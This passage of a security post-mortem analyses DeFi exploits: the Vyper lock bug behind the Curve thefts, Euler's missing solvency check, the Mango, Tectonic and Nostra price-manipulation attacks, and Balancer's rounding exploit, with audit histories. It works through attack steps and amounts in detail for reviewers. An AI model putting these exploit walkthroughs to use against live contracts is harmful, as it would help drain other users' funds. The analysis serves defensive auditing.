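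A locked function still blocked a second call to itself, so a simple test would have passed. But an attacker could now make a deposit during a withdrawal, because the deposit function checked a different flag. Vyper's own tests did not cover this case. The compiler could also print a list of storage locations, but each new flag overwrote the previous entry with the same name, so the list showed only one flag per name, with unexplained gaps between entries.

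Someone noticed the gaps and removed them, describing the problem as "not a semantic bug but an optimization bug", meaning that it wasted space. A second change completed the repair and added the missing test, in which one locked function calls another with the same lock name. Version 0.3.1 included both changes. The fault had gone undetected in the compiler from 21 July to 30 November 2021, through versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0. Nobody realised what it meant for contracts already on the blockchain, and the Vyper team did not warn the projects that might be using them. The corrected compiler and a test demonstrating the fault were then public for twenty months.

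On 30 July 2023, attackers drained four Curve pools. In the first theft, the attacker deposited 40,000 borrowed ether and received about 32,400 shares. The attacker then cashed in those shares and deposited another 40,000 ether while the pool was sending the payout. The pool had not yet cancelled the old shares, so it miscalculated and issued about 82,200 new ones. The attacker made a profit of around $11 million. Blockworks' *Curve suffers $70M exploit, but damage contained* put the day's total at more than $70 million. The amounts taken from the four pools add up to about $62 million at the prices of the time, including $5.4 million that a rescuer took and gave back.

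Nobody could have seen from the pools' source that the locks did not work. Checking the deployed bytecode against the published source would not have revealed the fault either, because the explorer uses the same compiler version and produces the same faulty bytecode. A proof about the source would have had to assume that the lock worked as the language specified.

The fault was visible in the bytecode. Robert Chen of the security company OtterSec was among the researchers who translated one pool's bytecode back into readable form on the day of the attack. Chen wrote in *Vyper hack timeline* that the deposit function used storage position 0 for its flag and the withdrawal function used position 2. Other people were still mistaking the thefts for read-only reentrancy, and Chen was glad they were, because the researchers were trying to keep the real fault secret from other attackers.

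The Vyper team responded by planning a written specification of the language, more formal verification, and rewards for finding faults in old compiler versions. Chen doubted that this sort of fault needed formal verification, since an ordinary test could have caught it. The history supports Chen. Yearn's tests had exposed the earlier fault in version 0.2.14 because they ran the compiled program, and Curve could have caught the later one with a test that attempted a deposit during a withdrawal.

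### How far a reviewer had to look

Reviewers could find the DAO's fault in the file under review. They had to read Cream's lending code together with AMP's code to find the fault there, and had to read other lenders' code together with Curve's to find the risk of using Curve's prices. The Vyper fault was in the compiler rather than in any contract's source, so reviewers had to examine the compiler or the bytecode, or run the compiled program.

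Reviewers can find faults in combinations of contracts if they have time to look beyond the agreed files. OpenZeppelin (2022) described one that ChainSecurity had found in Compound. Anyone could call a function that cleared out tokens sent to a market by mistake. The function was meant to block transfers of the market's own currency, which it identified by address, but one currency, TUSD, had two working addresses. A caller who gave the older address could have moved all the TUSD out of its market and roughly halved the rate at which the market priced its deposits. New depositors would then have received about twice as many shares as they should, at the expense of existing ones. The TUSD team fixed the problem in February 2022 before anyone exploited it. OpenZeppelin admitted that the faulty code was outside the scope of its audit and that the problem would probably have gone unnoticed without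 ChainSecurity.

Reviewers could see in the source code that both Cream and the pools drained in 2023 sent money before they had finished updating their records. The Vyper security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-5824-cm3x-3c38* (2023), lists that order among the conditions a contract had to meet to be at risk. A reviewer who insisted on the 2016 rule of updating records before sending money, even in contracts with a lock, could have prevented both thefts without knowing anything about AMP or the compiler.

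## Euler and Mango Markets: losses through flash loans and market prices

The people who robbed Cream and the first Curve pool did it mostly with flash loans. A contract can safely lend large sums to a stranger without collateral if the whole transaction fails unless the borrower repays before it ends. In outline, the lender's code looks like this:

```
function flashLoan(uint amount) external {
    uint start = token.balanceOf(address(this));
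    token.transfer(msg.sender, amount);             // lend
    Borrower(msg.sender).useLoan(amount);           // borrower's code runs
    require(token.balanceOf(address(this)) >= start + fee);
}
```

In a flash loan, the lending contract sends the money, runs the borrower's code and then checks its own balance. If the loan and the fee have not been returned, the check fails and the original transfer is cancelled too. The contract can therefore lend without checking who the borrower is or what the money is for.

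Reviewers of other contracts therefore cannot dismiss an attack just because it would take $30 million to carry out. Anyone who can write the attack program can borrow that sum for the length of one transaction.

Developers cannot test every combination of calls an attacker might make. A contract with ten public functions allows 10,000 different sequences of four calls, even with fixed amounts. Composability adds many more, because an attacker can also use any other contract on the blockchain between those calls.

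Many of these sequences involve prices. A contract that lends one token against another as collateral needs the price of both, but it cannot look anything up outside the blockchain, so it relies on an *oracle*, a source of outside facts. Oracles take their prices from the market, and a single buyer can move the price of a token that barely trades, according to TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026). Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs Oracle Exploits* notes that even a popular token may have few buyers and sellers on one exchange. If an oracle reads only that exchange, an attacker can take a flash loan, buy the token there until its price jumps, borrow against it at the new price and repay the flash loan, all in one transaction.

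Chowdhary (2026) reported in *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* that flash loan attackers have been moving away from this method. Faults in the contracts' own logic now account for 55% of the money lost to these attackers. Euler Finance lost about $197 million through such a fault in March 2023.

### Euler: giving money away at a profit

Euler was a lending service on Ethereum that opened in December 2021. Someone who deposited DAI, a token worth about a dollar, received eDAI, a receipt token that counted as collateral. Euler recorded debts in a second token, dDAI. If a borrower's debt came too close to the value of the collateral, anyone could *liquidate* the loan by taking on some of the debt in exchange for discounted collateral, much as at Cream. The discount gave outsiders a reason to liquidate risky loans before the debt exceeded the value of the collateral.

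A lender like Euler depends on the invariant that a user's collateral still covers their debt after any operation. Jon Stephens, who runs the audit company Veridise, wrote in August 2026 that Euler's functions for depositing, withdrawing, borrowing and transferring all ended with a call to `checkLiquidity`, which cancelled the transaction if it would leave the account with too little collateral to cover its debt.

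In July 2022 Euler added a function that did not make this call. The reason was a smaller fault, which all the earlier auditors had missed and which an outside researcher had reported through Euler's bounty programme. In a market that had no deposits yet, an attacker could set the exchange rate between a token and its receipt, and so steal the first deposit. The fault was worth fixing. Another lender, Sonne Finance, lost about $20 million in 2024 when somebody inflated the exchange rate of an empty market. Euler's fix worked for new markets but not for some of the existing ones. To correct the rate in those, the developers let users give some of their receipts to Euler's reserves. This is a simplified version:

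```
function donateToReserves(uint amount) external nonReentrant {
    require(balance[msg.sender] >= amount);
    balance[msg.sender] -= amount;     // user's collateral falls
    reserveBalance += amount;          // Euler's reserves rise
    // missing: checkLiquidity(msg.sender)
}
```

Euler Labs, the company that developed the service, published this history partly to answer rumours that the function was unaudited or a deliberate back door. The auditor Sherlock had reviewed the function and also insured Euler, so it stood to lose millions of dollars if it missed a fault.

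Rekt's *Euler Finance* counted six auditors, but it is unclear how many of them had read the new function. Omniscia, for example, told reporters it had examined only Euler's connection to Chainlink's price oracles. Sherlock accepted responsibility for missing the fault and agreed to pay $4.5 million. According to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023), Sherlock called this the first time an auditor had paid back millions for a missed vulnerability.

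The attack also used two features that were working as intended. Euler let users create collateral and debt together, as if they had repeatedly borrowed DAI and redeposited it, until the debt reached 95% of the collateral. The discount for liquidators grew as a loan got worse, up to 20%.

The table shows how the attack on the DAI market unfolded, in millions of DAI, using amounts from the security companies CertiK and BlockSec. It counts each eDAI as about 1.02 DAI because Euler issued 195.6 million eDAI against 200 million of new debt.

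| Step | Collateral | Debt | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Take a flash loan of 30 and deposit 20 of it | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2. Create 200 of collateral and 200 of debt | 220 | 200 | 20 |
| 3. Repay 10 of debt with the rest of the flash loan | 220 | 190 | 30 |
| 4. Create another 200 of each | 420 | 390 | 30 |
| 5. Donate 100 million eDAI | 318 | 390 | −72 |

Up to step 4 the account was within Euler's limits, with debt at 93% of collateral. The donation left its collateral 72 million short of its debt. A second contract controlled by the attacker then liquidated the first. It received all 318 million of collateral for taking on about 254 million of debt, the full 20% discount, for a gain of 64 million. The attacker had put in only 30 million. The remaining 136 million of debt stayed with the first contract, which had no collateral left and could be abandoned.

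Most of these millions existed only in Euler's records, and the attacker could withdraw only the DAI that the market held. That was enough to repay the flash loan and keep about 8.9 million DAI. A stranger's trading bot had copied the attacker's contract within twelve seconds and carried out this first theft. The DAI still went to the attacker because, according to the bot's owner, the copied code could send the money only to an address written into it. The attacker then used the same method in other markets, where the losses included about $135 million in tokens linked to ether and $34 million in USDC, a dollar token.

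### What a reviewer of the new function could have seen

On its own, the function only lets people give away their own money. Euler Labs thought this explained why everyone had missed the fault, since no ordinary user would want to donate so much that they became insolvent. The profit came from the borrowing limit and the discount, which were in other parts of the code. Stephens argues that an auditor who reviews only the lines that have changed can do the job properly without ever reading those parts.

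But a reviewer could have caught the flaw by listing every function that can change a user's balance and confirming that each one checks the user's solvency, without working out how anyone could profit. Stephens recommends doing this at the start of an audit and including every such function, whether or not it looks risky. Veridise sells a tool that applies such rules automatically. When run on Euler's receipt contract with this rule, it flagged only `donateToReserves`.

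The rule was Euler's own, and its developers had already applied it in the comparable functions. The objections that the right rule is easier to choose after a theft, and that Stephens has a product to sell, are therefore weak in this case.

The damage spread to projects that had built on Euler. Angle had about $17 million there, and the currency it issued lost its fixed value. Balancer, Idle and Yield also had deposits in Euler. To protect these projects, reviewers would have had to read Euler's contracts as well as the projects' own.

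Euler's users got their money back after three weeks of threats and negotiation. The last payments arrived on 3 April 2023. Euler Labs valued the returned funds at about $240 million, more than the original loss, because the price of ether had risen. The Block's *Euler hacker returns $31 million* gave a lower total of just over $177 million, which it described as all the project could expect after the bounty it had offered. The attacker claimed to be inexperienced and told one of Euler's founders that they had not been sure the attack would work. Euler Labs believed it would have had very little hope of recovering the money from organised criminals or a state.

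### Mango Markets: a price that was real and misleading

Mango Markets was an exchange and lender that ran on smart contracts on the Solana blockchain. In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from it without exploiting a bug in its code.

Mango let its users trade *perpetual futures*, which are bets on a token's price with no end date. A user whose bet was ahead could borrow against the gain before closing the bet. Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two accounts and used one to buy futures on about 483 million MNGO, Mango's own token, from the other at just under four cents each. He then bought MNGO tokens on the outside exchanges that supplied Mango's oracle with prices. Few people traded MNGO, so his purchases pushed the price to a peak of about 91 cents.

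At that price the winning account had gained more than $400 million on paper. The other account had lost the same amount, but it held only its $5 million. Eisenberg used the winning account to borrow and withdraw about $110 million in other currencies from Mango's depositors. The price of MNGO then collapsed, leaving the collateral worth far less than the loans.

The oracle had reported actual trading prices. Chainlink, which runs oracles, calls this market manipulation rather than an oracle fault. That distinction suits an oracle company, but it is fair here because a more accurate report of MNGO's market price would still have shown the rise.

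Lenders of this type usually enforce a rule that can be written as

debt ≤ c × p × q

where q is the number of tokens held as collateral, p is their price and c is the share of their value that the lender will advance. A program can check this after every operation, and a machine can prove that it always does. A proof of this kind would have failed for Euler because of the donation function. For a lender in Mango's position it could have succeeded, since the loans were within the limit at the reported price.

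The rule protects depositors only if selling the collateral would raise about p × q. For a thinly traded token this is false, because the last buyer paid p for a small amount and there may be no buyers for the rest. The price Eisenberg reached also depended on his own purchases, so it could not last once he stopped. None of this appears in the contract. The rule depends on an assumption about traders on other exchanges, and a reviewer would have had to look at those exchanges to test it.

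### "The code allowed it"

In 2016, someone claiming to be the DAO attacker argued that whatever the program permitted was legitimate. Eisenberg's lawyers made a similar argument to a jury. According to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*, they said that he had followed a "successful, legal trading strategy" and that Mango had allowed the trades. Prosecutors replied that he clearly knew he was committing crimes. In April 2024, after a nine-day trial, the jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

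Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions on 23 May 2025, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025). He threw out the two commodities convictions because of venue, the rule that prosecutors must bring a case in a place with a sufficient connection to the crime. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two links to the New York court that the government had offered. A company working for AscendEX, one of the exchanges where Eisenberg had bought MNGO, had staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried to withdraw MNGO because of the false price. The judge found that neither was an essential part of what Eisenberg had done.

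The wire fraud charge also failed on venue, and the government had not proved a material misrepresentation. This second ground did help the argument about code. The judge found that the evidence did not support the jury's view that Eisenberg had made false statements to Mango, a platform run by smart contracts. He acquitted Eisenberg on this charge only. Prosecutors could still decide to pursue the other two, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

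So the ruling did not establish that anything a contract permits is legal. In *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the law firm WilmerHale reads the ruling as accepting that a platform's code can shape what its users are entitled to expect of one another. But according to the firm, the court judged Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, so Mango's code could not excuse what he did to the price there.

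### Tectonic and Nostra: the same assumption in 2026

Mango's loss was well known, but lenders kept accepting thinly traded tokens as collateral. Tectonic, the largest lender on the Cronos blockchain, accepted its own token, TONIC. On 30 August 2026 an attacker pushed TONIC's price up roughly a hundredfold in about twenty minutes and borrowed against it in nine markets. Early reports put the sum at $75 million, but Cronos later raised it to $120.4 million, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). The operators of Cronos reversed most of the theft by returning the whole blockchain to an earlier state.

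Tectonic lent only 20% of the value of any TONIC that users put up. The price could therefore fall by almost 80% before a loan exceeded its collateral, but the limit offered much less protection against a price that had just been pushed up. After a hundredfold rise, TONIC that had been worth $1 would support a loan of $20. Any rise of more than fivefold would have made the maximum loan worth more than the tokens had been before the rise. The attacker then only had to spend less on moving the price than they borrowed.

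Tectonic would probably have lost little business by refusing TONIC as collateral, since its users had put up just $26,000 of it in all of August. TRM Labs found that people had traded only about $306,000 of TONIC in the week before the attack, and the attacker borrowed nearly 400 times that amount. Halborn's *Explained* (2026) identified the illiquid token as the root cause.

Tectonic had set the 20% limit in February 2022. TONIC traded $929 million over its 57 months, about $16 million a month on average, so its market must have been far busier at some point than it was in August 2026. The limit may have been reasonable when Tectonic chose it. If so, a review in 2022 could have correctly approved it, and that approval would have become outdated without any change to the program.

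Auditors may not consider such settings. ChainSecurity's *Angle AngleBorrowingModule Audit*, for instance, lists the files it covers and excludes the economic model and the chosen economic parameters. This is reasonable for a specialist in code, but somebody else must then examine the limits and keep examining them as markets change.

Nostra, a lender on the Starknet network, had more direct warnings. In March 2025 it suspended borrowing against two tokens because its oracle had overstated their prices about threefold, and it admitted that it had no fallback price source. In September 2026 one account borrowed about $3.5 million against Nostra's own token, NSTR. One researcher estimated that this collateral was worth about $421. The oracle's operator, Pragma, says it had told Nostra beforehand that the price feed was high-risk.

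Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) reconstructs the attack. The attacker created a new exchange pool for NSTR, with a small amount of a bitcoin-backed token on the other side. GeckoTerminal, a website that collects prices from many pools, apparently began to use this one as a reference for NSTR. A small purchase in the pool then raised the quoted price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99. Pragma's oracle also had a correct price from another source, but it averaged the two despite the obvious mismatch. As a result, Nostra valued NSTR at about $50, roughly 8,300 times its real price.

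A second source therefore gave almost no protection, because averaging the two only halved an enormous error. Taking the middle value of three independent sources would have removed the error, but it would not have helped Mango or Tectonic if the attacker had moved the price on most of the exchanges those sources read.

Nostra's attacker used no flash loan, and Tectonic's held up a price for twenty minutes, which a flash loan could not have done. Attacks like these may explain why TRM Labs had counted 32 price manipulation attacks in 2026 by early September, already a record for any year, even though Chowdhary describes attackers as abandoning flash loans. An oracle that ignores sudden price changes within one transaction can stop a flash loan attack but can still accept a price that someone pays to keep high for several minutes. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told The Record's Greig, "The vulnerability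 is in how protocols value collateral."

One partial remedy is to limit how much of a risky token a lender will accept as collateral. The lender Venus had capped THE, the token of the exchange Thena, at 14.5 million tokens. In March 2026 an attacker still built up 53.2 million THE as collateral and borrowed about $14.9 million against it. Venus's account, *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* (2026), attributes the incident to a combination of thin trading in THE and a fault in the code. The attacker got around the cap by "donating" tokens to Venus's THE market, a route that Venus had inherited from Compound's design. After the liquidations, Venus was left with a little over $2 million of debt that nobody would repay.

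## Balancer, 2025: a rounding error that audits and proofs did not cover

Balancer, an exchange on Ethereum and several other blockchains, calculates prices from the tokens it holds, whereas Mango, Tectonic and Nostra lent against prices that came from outside their own code. On 3 November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error in Balancer's calculation to take more than $100 million from Balancer v2 on nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) gives a total of over $125 million, including losses at exchanges that had copied Balancer's code, with about $45 million reportedly recovered. Four security companies had audited parts of Balancer v2, and one had formally verified some properties of the type of pool the attacker drained.

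### How a pool sets its prices

Balancer's users trade against shared pools of tokens, as Curve's do. The shares that suppliers receive are themselves tokens.

A simple kind of pool sets its prices by keeping the product of its two balances constant. Suppose it holds 100 of token A and 100 of token B, so the product is 10,000. If a trader adds 25 A, the pool holds 125 A, and its balance of B must fall to 10,000 ÷ 125 = 80, so the trader receives 20 B. A further 25 A would buy only about 13 B, because B becomes more expensive as the pool holds less of it.

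Exchange developers call the constant number the pool's *invariant*, using the word for the number itself rather than for a rule. The number measures what the shareholders own, so a trade must never reduce it.

The attacker drained *stable pools*, which hold tokens that should trade at a nearly fixed rate, such as ether and tokens that represent staked ether. These pools use a more complicated formula, based on Curve's, with an invariant called D. The price stays almost level while the pool has plenty of both tokens and climbs steeply when one has nearly run out. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) gives the approximate price of a share:

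share price = D ÷ number of shares

If D falls and the number of shares does not, the shares become cheaper.

These pools were also *composable*, which Balancer's *Composable Stable Pools* defines as allowing swaps to and from the pool's own share token. A trader could therefore exchange shares for ether in an ordinary swap. Balancer let traders combine many swaps into a batch and settle only the final balance. A trader could spend shares they did not own as long as they bought enough back before the batch ended, which had much the same effect as a flash loan.

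### The faulty step

Contracts calculate in whole numbers. Ether's smallest unit, the *wei*, is 10⁻¹⁸ of an ether, so the loss of a fraction of a wei is usually harmless. Before each calculation, Balancer converted every amount to a common scale:

scaled amount = floor(amount × factor ÷ 10¹⁸)

"Floor" means dropping any fraction. The factor included the token's exchange rate. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the auditor OpenZeppelin, took a typical factor from the attack, 1058132408689971699. With this factor, one unit of the token counted as about 1.058 units in the calculation. The table applies the factor to three amounts.

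| Amount in smallest units | Exact scaled amount | After rounding down | Proportion lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 17.988 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 52.907 | 52 | 1.7% |
| 17,000,000 | 17,988,250.948 | 17,988,250 | 0.000005% |

Rounding down always loses less than one unit. That loss can be significant when the amount is 18 units, but it is negligible when the amount is 18 million. Even 17 million wei is worth far less than a cent.

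Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the usual rule is to round in favour of the pool. Balancer broke this rule when a trader asked for an exact amount and the pool had to calculate the charge. The code rounded the requested amount down, so it charged for less than the trader took. It rounded the final charge up, but had calculated it from the rounded-down amount.

An error of less than one unit can do much more damage if the trader buys nearly all of the pool's balance of a token. In the transaction that Brener and colleagues studied, the attacker repeatedly bought 17 units from a balance of 18. The simple product rule is enough to show why this matters. Suppose the pool also holds 1,000 units of a second token, which needs no scaling.

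| | Exact calculation | With Balancer's rounding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaled balance of first token | 19.046 | 19 |
| Scaled amount the trader takes | 17.988 | 17 |
| Left in the pool | 1.058 | 2 |
| Second token needed to keep the product constant | 18,000 | 9,500 |
| Trader pays | 17,000 | 8,500 |

Only one unit is left in the pool, worth 1.058, but the rounded calculation gives two, so the trader pays half the correct price. If the trader then sells the 17 units back, the pool pays out about 8,972 of the second token, 472 more than the trader paid. The pool again has 18 units of the first token, but its balance of the second has fallen from 1,000 to 528.

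### Turning the error into money

A stable pool normally held thousands of ether, so the attacker first had to empty it almost completely. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* gives the amounts for a pool of ether and wstETH, a staked-ether token with an exchange rate of about 1.218. All of this happened in one batch:

1. The attacker spent about 6,826 shares they did not own and received 4,271 wstETH and 1,977 ether. This left exactly 100 billion of the smallest units of each token in the pool, or one ten-millionth of a token.
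2. They bought wstETH until 5 units were left, and then bought 4 of those 5. The scaled amount should have been 4.87, but the code rounded it to 4.
3. They sold some wstETH back for ether, which set the pool up for another round.
4. After 25 rounds, the pool held 299 units of wstETH and about 6.6 billion wei of ether.
5. They bought 6,846 shares for about 11 wstETH and 13 ether.

Stable pools don't follow the product rule, but they behave similarly when almost empty. In step 2, the first 99,999,999,995 units of wstETH cost about 222 trillion wei, and the next four cost another 162 trillion.

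The attacker profited by lowering the share price. In step 1, they sold the borrowed shares at about the normal price. The tokens they gained in steps 2 to 4 were worth less than a cent, but the small swaps reduced D without changing the number of shares, so each share became much cheaper. In step 5, the attacker bought back all the shares they owed, and about 20 more, for less than half a percent of what they had sold them for. They kept roughly 4,260 wstETH and 1,964 ether.

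BlockSec found that the attacker had written a helper contract to simulate the swaps and choose the amounts. Balancer's formula has no simple solution, so the code finds one by repeated approximation. This sometimes failed with such extreme balances, and the attacker's program then retried with nine-tenths of the amount. The attacker left the gains inside Balancer as a credit and withdrew them in a second transaction, probably to make the attack harder to detect.

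The helper contract was public. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that the first copycat transaction came 53 minutes after the first attack, and that 27 other projects had the same flaw in code they had copied.

### A comment that stopped being true

The rounding was harmless when Balancer's developers first wrote it. In early 2021, the factor only adjusted for the number of decimal places in a token. The dollar token USDC has 6 and ether has 18, so the code multiplied an amount of USDC by 10¹², a whole number, which left no fraction to drop.

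In a comment, the developers acknowledged that amounts coming in and going out should normally round in different directions, but explained that they rounded everything the same way here because they expected the impact to be "minimal". They added that there was "no rounding error unless `_scalingFactor()` is overriden".

In Solidity, a contract can inherit another contract's code and *override*, or replace, some of its functions. According to Brener and colleagues, Balancer's developers first overrode the scaling function on 16 July 2021, for a new type of pool whose scaling factor included an exchange rate. That September they made the same change for two more types, including the StablePhantomPool, which they later renamed ComposableStablePool. The condition that made the rounding function safe no longer held, although nobody had changed the function itself.

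Brener and colleagues quote a version of the comment that lacks the warning about overriding. The code that Certora and BlockSec quoted after the attack still included the warning, so anyone who read that version of the function could have checked whether the warning's condition still held.

### Three chances to catch it

The table lists the main code reviews and changes, with dates from Brener and colleagues, Trail of Bits, Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) and Balancer.

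| Date | Event | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February to March 2021 | OpenZeppelin audit | The central vault, batch swaps and the first stable and weighted pools |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits audit | The vault and the same pools |
| April 2021 | Certora audit | The vault |
| 16 July 2021 | Code change | First override of the scaling function |
| 23 August to 10 September 2021 | OpenZeppelin audit | Changes to the stable pool and its maths |
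| 1 and 20 September 2021 | Code changes | Linear pool and StablePhantomPool, both with the override |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits audit | Linear pool and StablePhantomPool |
| June to September 2022 | Certora audit and proof | Composable stable pool |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits audit | Composable stable pool, without the maths library |

OpenZeppelin's first audit included the rounding function and its comment, which was true at the time. The developers added the linear pool during the second audit and the StablePhantomPool ten days after it ended, and neither was in its scope. OpenZeppelin therefore has a good answer to the charge that it missed the fault. (Its audit of an earlier version of Balancer had listed the finding "Rounding errors are not always in favor of the pool", at low severity, as OpenZeppelin's *Balancer contracts audit* shows.)

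Trail of Bits came much closer. In April 2021 it found several similar rounding faults with a *fuzzer*, a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs, and gave Balancer a guide to choosing rounding directions. In October it reported a problem with how linear pools used the stable pools' maths library. The auditors could not tell whether it was exploitable, so they marked it "undetermined severity" and recommended fuzzing to confirm the rounding direction of every operation.

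After the attack, Trail of Bits wrote that the attacker had used the same vulnerability. Trail of Bits describes the October audit as a review of linear pools, but Balancer lists both linear pools and the StablePhantomPool in its scope. If Balancer's list is right, the audit that reported the problem also had in scope the StablePhantomPool, which later became the ComposableStablePool.

The second chance came in September 2022, when Trail of Bits reviewed the composable pool under its new name. The audit scope explicitly excluded the maths library. The faulty multiplication was outside the library, in a step that ran before it, so an auditor could still have found it. But the library determined how much a nearly empty pool charged. Without it, an auditor who noticed the lost fraction could not have calculated what it was worth to an attacker, the question left open in 2021.

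Trail of Bits says in its defence that few in the industry considered rounding a serious risk in 2021, and that other kinds of fault caused that year's biggest thefts. It has since become stricter. It rated the arithmetic of Balancer's linear pools "Moderate" in 2021, but would now rate code without a full rounding strategy "Weak". The defence is reasonable for 2021, but it doesn't apply to what happened in 2023.

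On 11 August 2023 an outside researcher reported a way to drain Balancer's linear pools, according to Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review*. The attacker would borrow shares within a batch and exchange them for nearly all of the pool's tokens. They would then make many tiny swaps, each of which gained a little from rounding and lowered the value of the shares, and buy the shares back at the lower price. An attacker used this method on Balancer's stable pools in 2025.

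Balancer paid the researcher $1 million, paused the pools it could and urged users to withdraw from the rest. Attackers still took about $2.12 million from Balancer and a copy of it called Beethoven X, according to BlockSec's *Tiny Rounding Down, Big Fund Losses* (2023). Those thefts also depended on a second fault, which reset a pool's exchange rate when its supply of shares reached zero. Balancer considered that fault the critical one and the rounding only a contributing factor, while BlockSec thought both were necessary. Balancer's view may have drawn attention away from rounding in other pools.

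By then it was clear that rounding errors in linear pools could be worth millions, which answered the question from October 2021 at least for those pools. The natural next step was to look for other pools with borrowable shares, batch swaps and rounding that favoured the trader, and the composable stable pools had all three.

Spearbit (2024) gave similar advice when it audited a copy of Balancer v2 for the Berachain blockchain. It recommended listing every past problem with Balancer and making sure that the copy dealt with each, and its example list included the 2023 attack. Spearbit found no problems above low severity. A year later, the copy lost about $12 million to the rounding fault, according to CertiK.

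### What Certora had proved

Certora worked on the composable pool from June to September 2022. Its report states that its prover had shown the contracts to be "correct with respect to the formal rules" that the two teams wrote. After the attack, Certora explained what the main rules had established:

- The share balances of all users never add up to more than the total number of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

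The first rule is similar to the one for Box, in which recorded balances could not exceed the money in the contract. Together with the second, it prevents anyone from creating shares out of nothing. The attacker's tiny swaps exchanged one token for another and created no shares, so neither rule restricted their price.

The second rule also did not protect the pool when the attacker bought the shares back. According to Immunefi, Balancer's pools create a large stock of shares at the start and sell from it, so a purchase does not have to create new ones. Even if this purchase had created shares, the attacker put assets into the pool in return, and the rule as Certora words it does not specify how much is enough.

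Certora now names two rules that would have caught the fault. One is that a trader who swaps a token for another and back again must never end up with more than they started with. The worked example above breaks this rule, since the trader gains 472. The other is that no operation may reduce the value of a share. If D and S are the invariant and the number of shares before an operation, and D′ and S′ are the same quantities afterwards, the rule is

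D′ ÷ S′ ≥ D ÷ S

The attacker's small swaps broke it because they lowered D and left S unchanged. Neither rule requires knowledge of scaling factors or the attack. Both express a shareholder's expectation that other people's trades should not make the shares worth less.

Better rules might still not have been enough in 2022, because Certora had replaced the functions in the maths library with simplified versions to make the proofs manageable. Certora concedes that this can hide small rounding errors that build up. A proof about the simplified functions might not hold for the real ones, particularly in a pool with only a few units left.

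Certora ran into the same difficulty with Balancer v3, which the attack did not affect. It could not always prove properties of the complete system because the calculations were too complex. It proved the rule about swapping back and forth for a simplified pool and added ordinary tests for the rest. This is weaker than a full proof, but the prover checks every possible amount, including tiny amounts that a person writing tests might not think to try.

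Rounding can also be part of the property itself. *Formal State-Machine Models for Uniswap v3 Concentrated-Liquidity AMMs* (2025) does this for a pool that follows the product rule and charges no fees. Let X and Y be the two balances and K their product. After a trader adds some of the first token, its balance is X′, and the contract sets the other to floor(K ÷ X′). The rounding drops less than one unit of the second token, so the product changes by less than X′. If the first balance never exceeds some limit B, then after n swaps

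|Kₙ − K₀| ≤ n × B

For a pool with a million units of each token and a B of two million, a hundred swaps can change the product by at most 0.02%. With ten units of each and a B of twenty, K is only 100, so the bound would allow the pool to lose everything after five swaps. Balancer scaled its amounts differently, so this theorem does not cover its fault. But a bound like this shows the danger of tiny balances, and would lead a reviewer to ask whether anything keeps balances large. Balancer had a minimum balance, but according to its developers' explanation in ForkLog's *Balancer Team Identifies Cause of $128 Million Hack*, balances could temporarily fall below it because swaps were settled only at the end of a batch.

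A single multiplication in Balancer's code broke the rule that "rounding must favor the protocol." Trail of Bits concludes that this rule is no longer sufficient, because errors can arise over a series of operations even when each one seems to follow it. That may be true in general, but a reviewer who had checked who gained from every rounding step would have found this fault without working out the attack, just as a reviewer who had listed Euler's functions would have found the missing solvency check.

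### What the number of audits meant

Rekt credited Balancer with "over a dozen audit reports" since 2020. Balancer's own lists for v2 are shorter. Its documentation lists ten reports, and its code repository lists eleven, the extra one being Certora's 2023 review of the Timelock Authorizer contract.

Only three of the eleven reports, the two later Trail of Bits audits and Certora's, covered the composable stable pool or its predecessor. Two others covered the Timelock Authorizer, which is listed as still awaiting deployment. ABDK, the fourth company, appears only once, for an earlier review of that contract. Brener and colleagues also say that the four firms examined different parts of Balancer. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to how many people had examined the code that failed.

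After the attack, some commentators questioned whether audits were worth anything. Brener and colleagues replied that OpenZeppelin alone had found more than 700 critical and high-severity faults before release. They blamed the way clients buy separate audits for separate pieces of code, which makes auditors lose track of how new code affects old code. They recommend a long-term auditor who follows every change. OpenZeppelin sells this kind of service and had a reputation to defend, but the dates support part of its argument. Someone who had read the scaling function in March 2021 and then reviewed the override in July would have had a good chance of connecting them.

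An audit found this vulnerability four years before the theft, which contradicts the claim that audits are worthless. But continuous review might not have prevented the loss. Trail of Bits had reviewed Balancer's pools three times in eighteen months and knew from the first review that the code had rounding problems. Certora had worked with Balancer for four years. Both firms had the familiarity that Brener and colleagues recommend, though neither had a contract to check every change.

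The more specific failure was that nobody settled the October 2021 finding. The auditors rated it "undetermined severity" because they did not know whether the fault was dangerous, and they recommended a way to find out. Balancer and its auditors should have kept the question open until somebody answered it, and returned to it whenever Balancer's developers added a pool that used the same arithmetic. They could have done this even with separate audits, by starting each new audit scope with the unresolved findings of the last.

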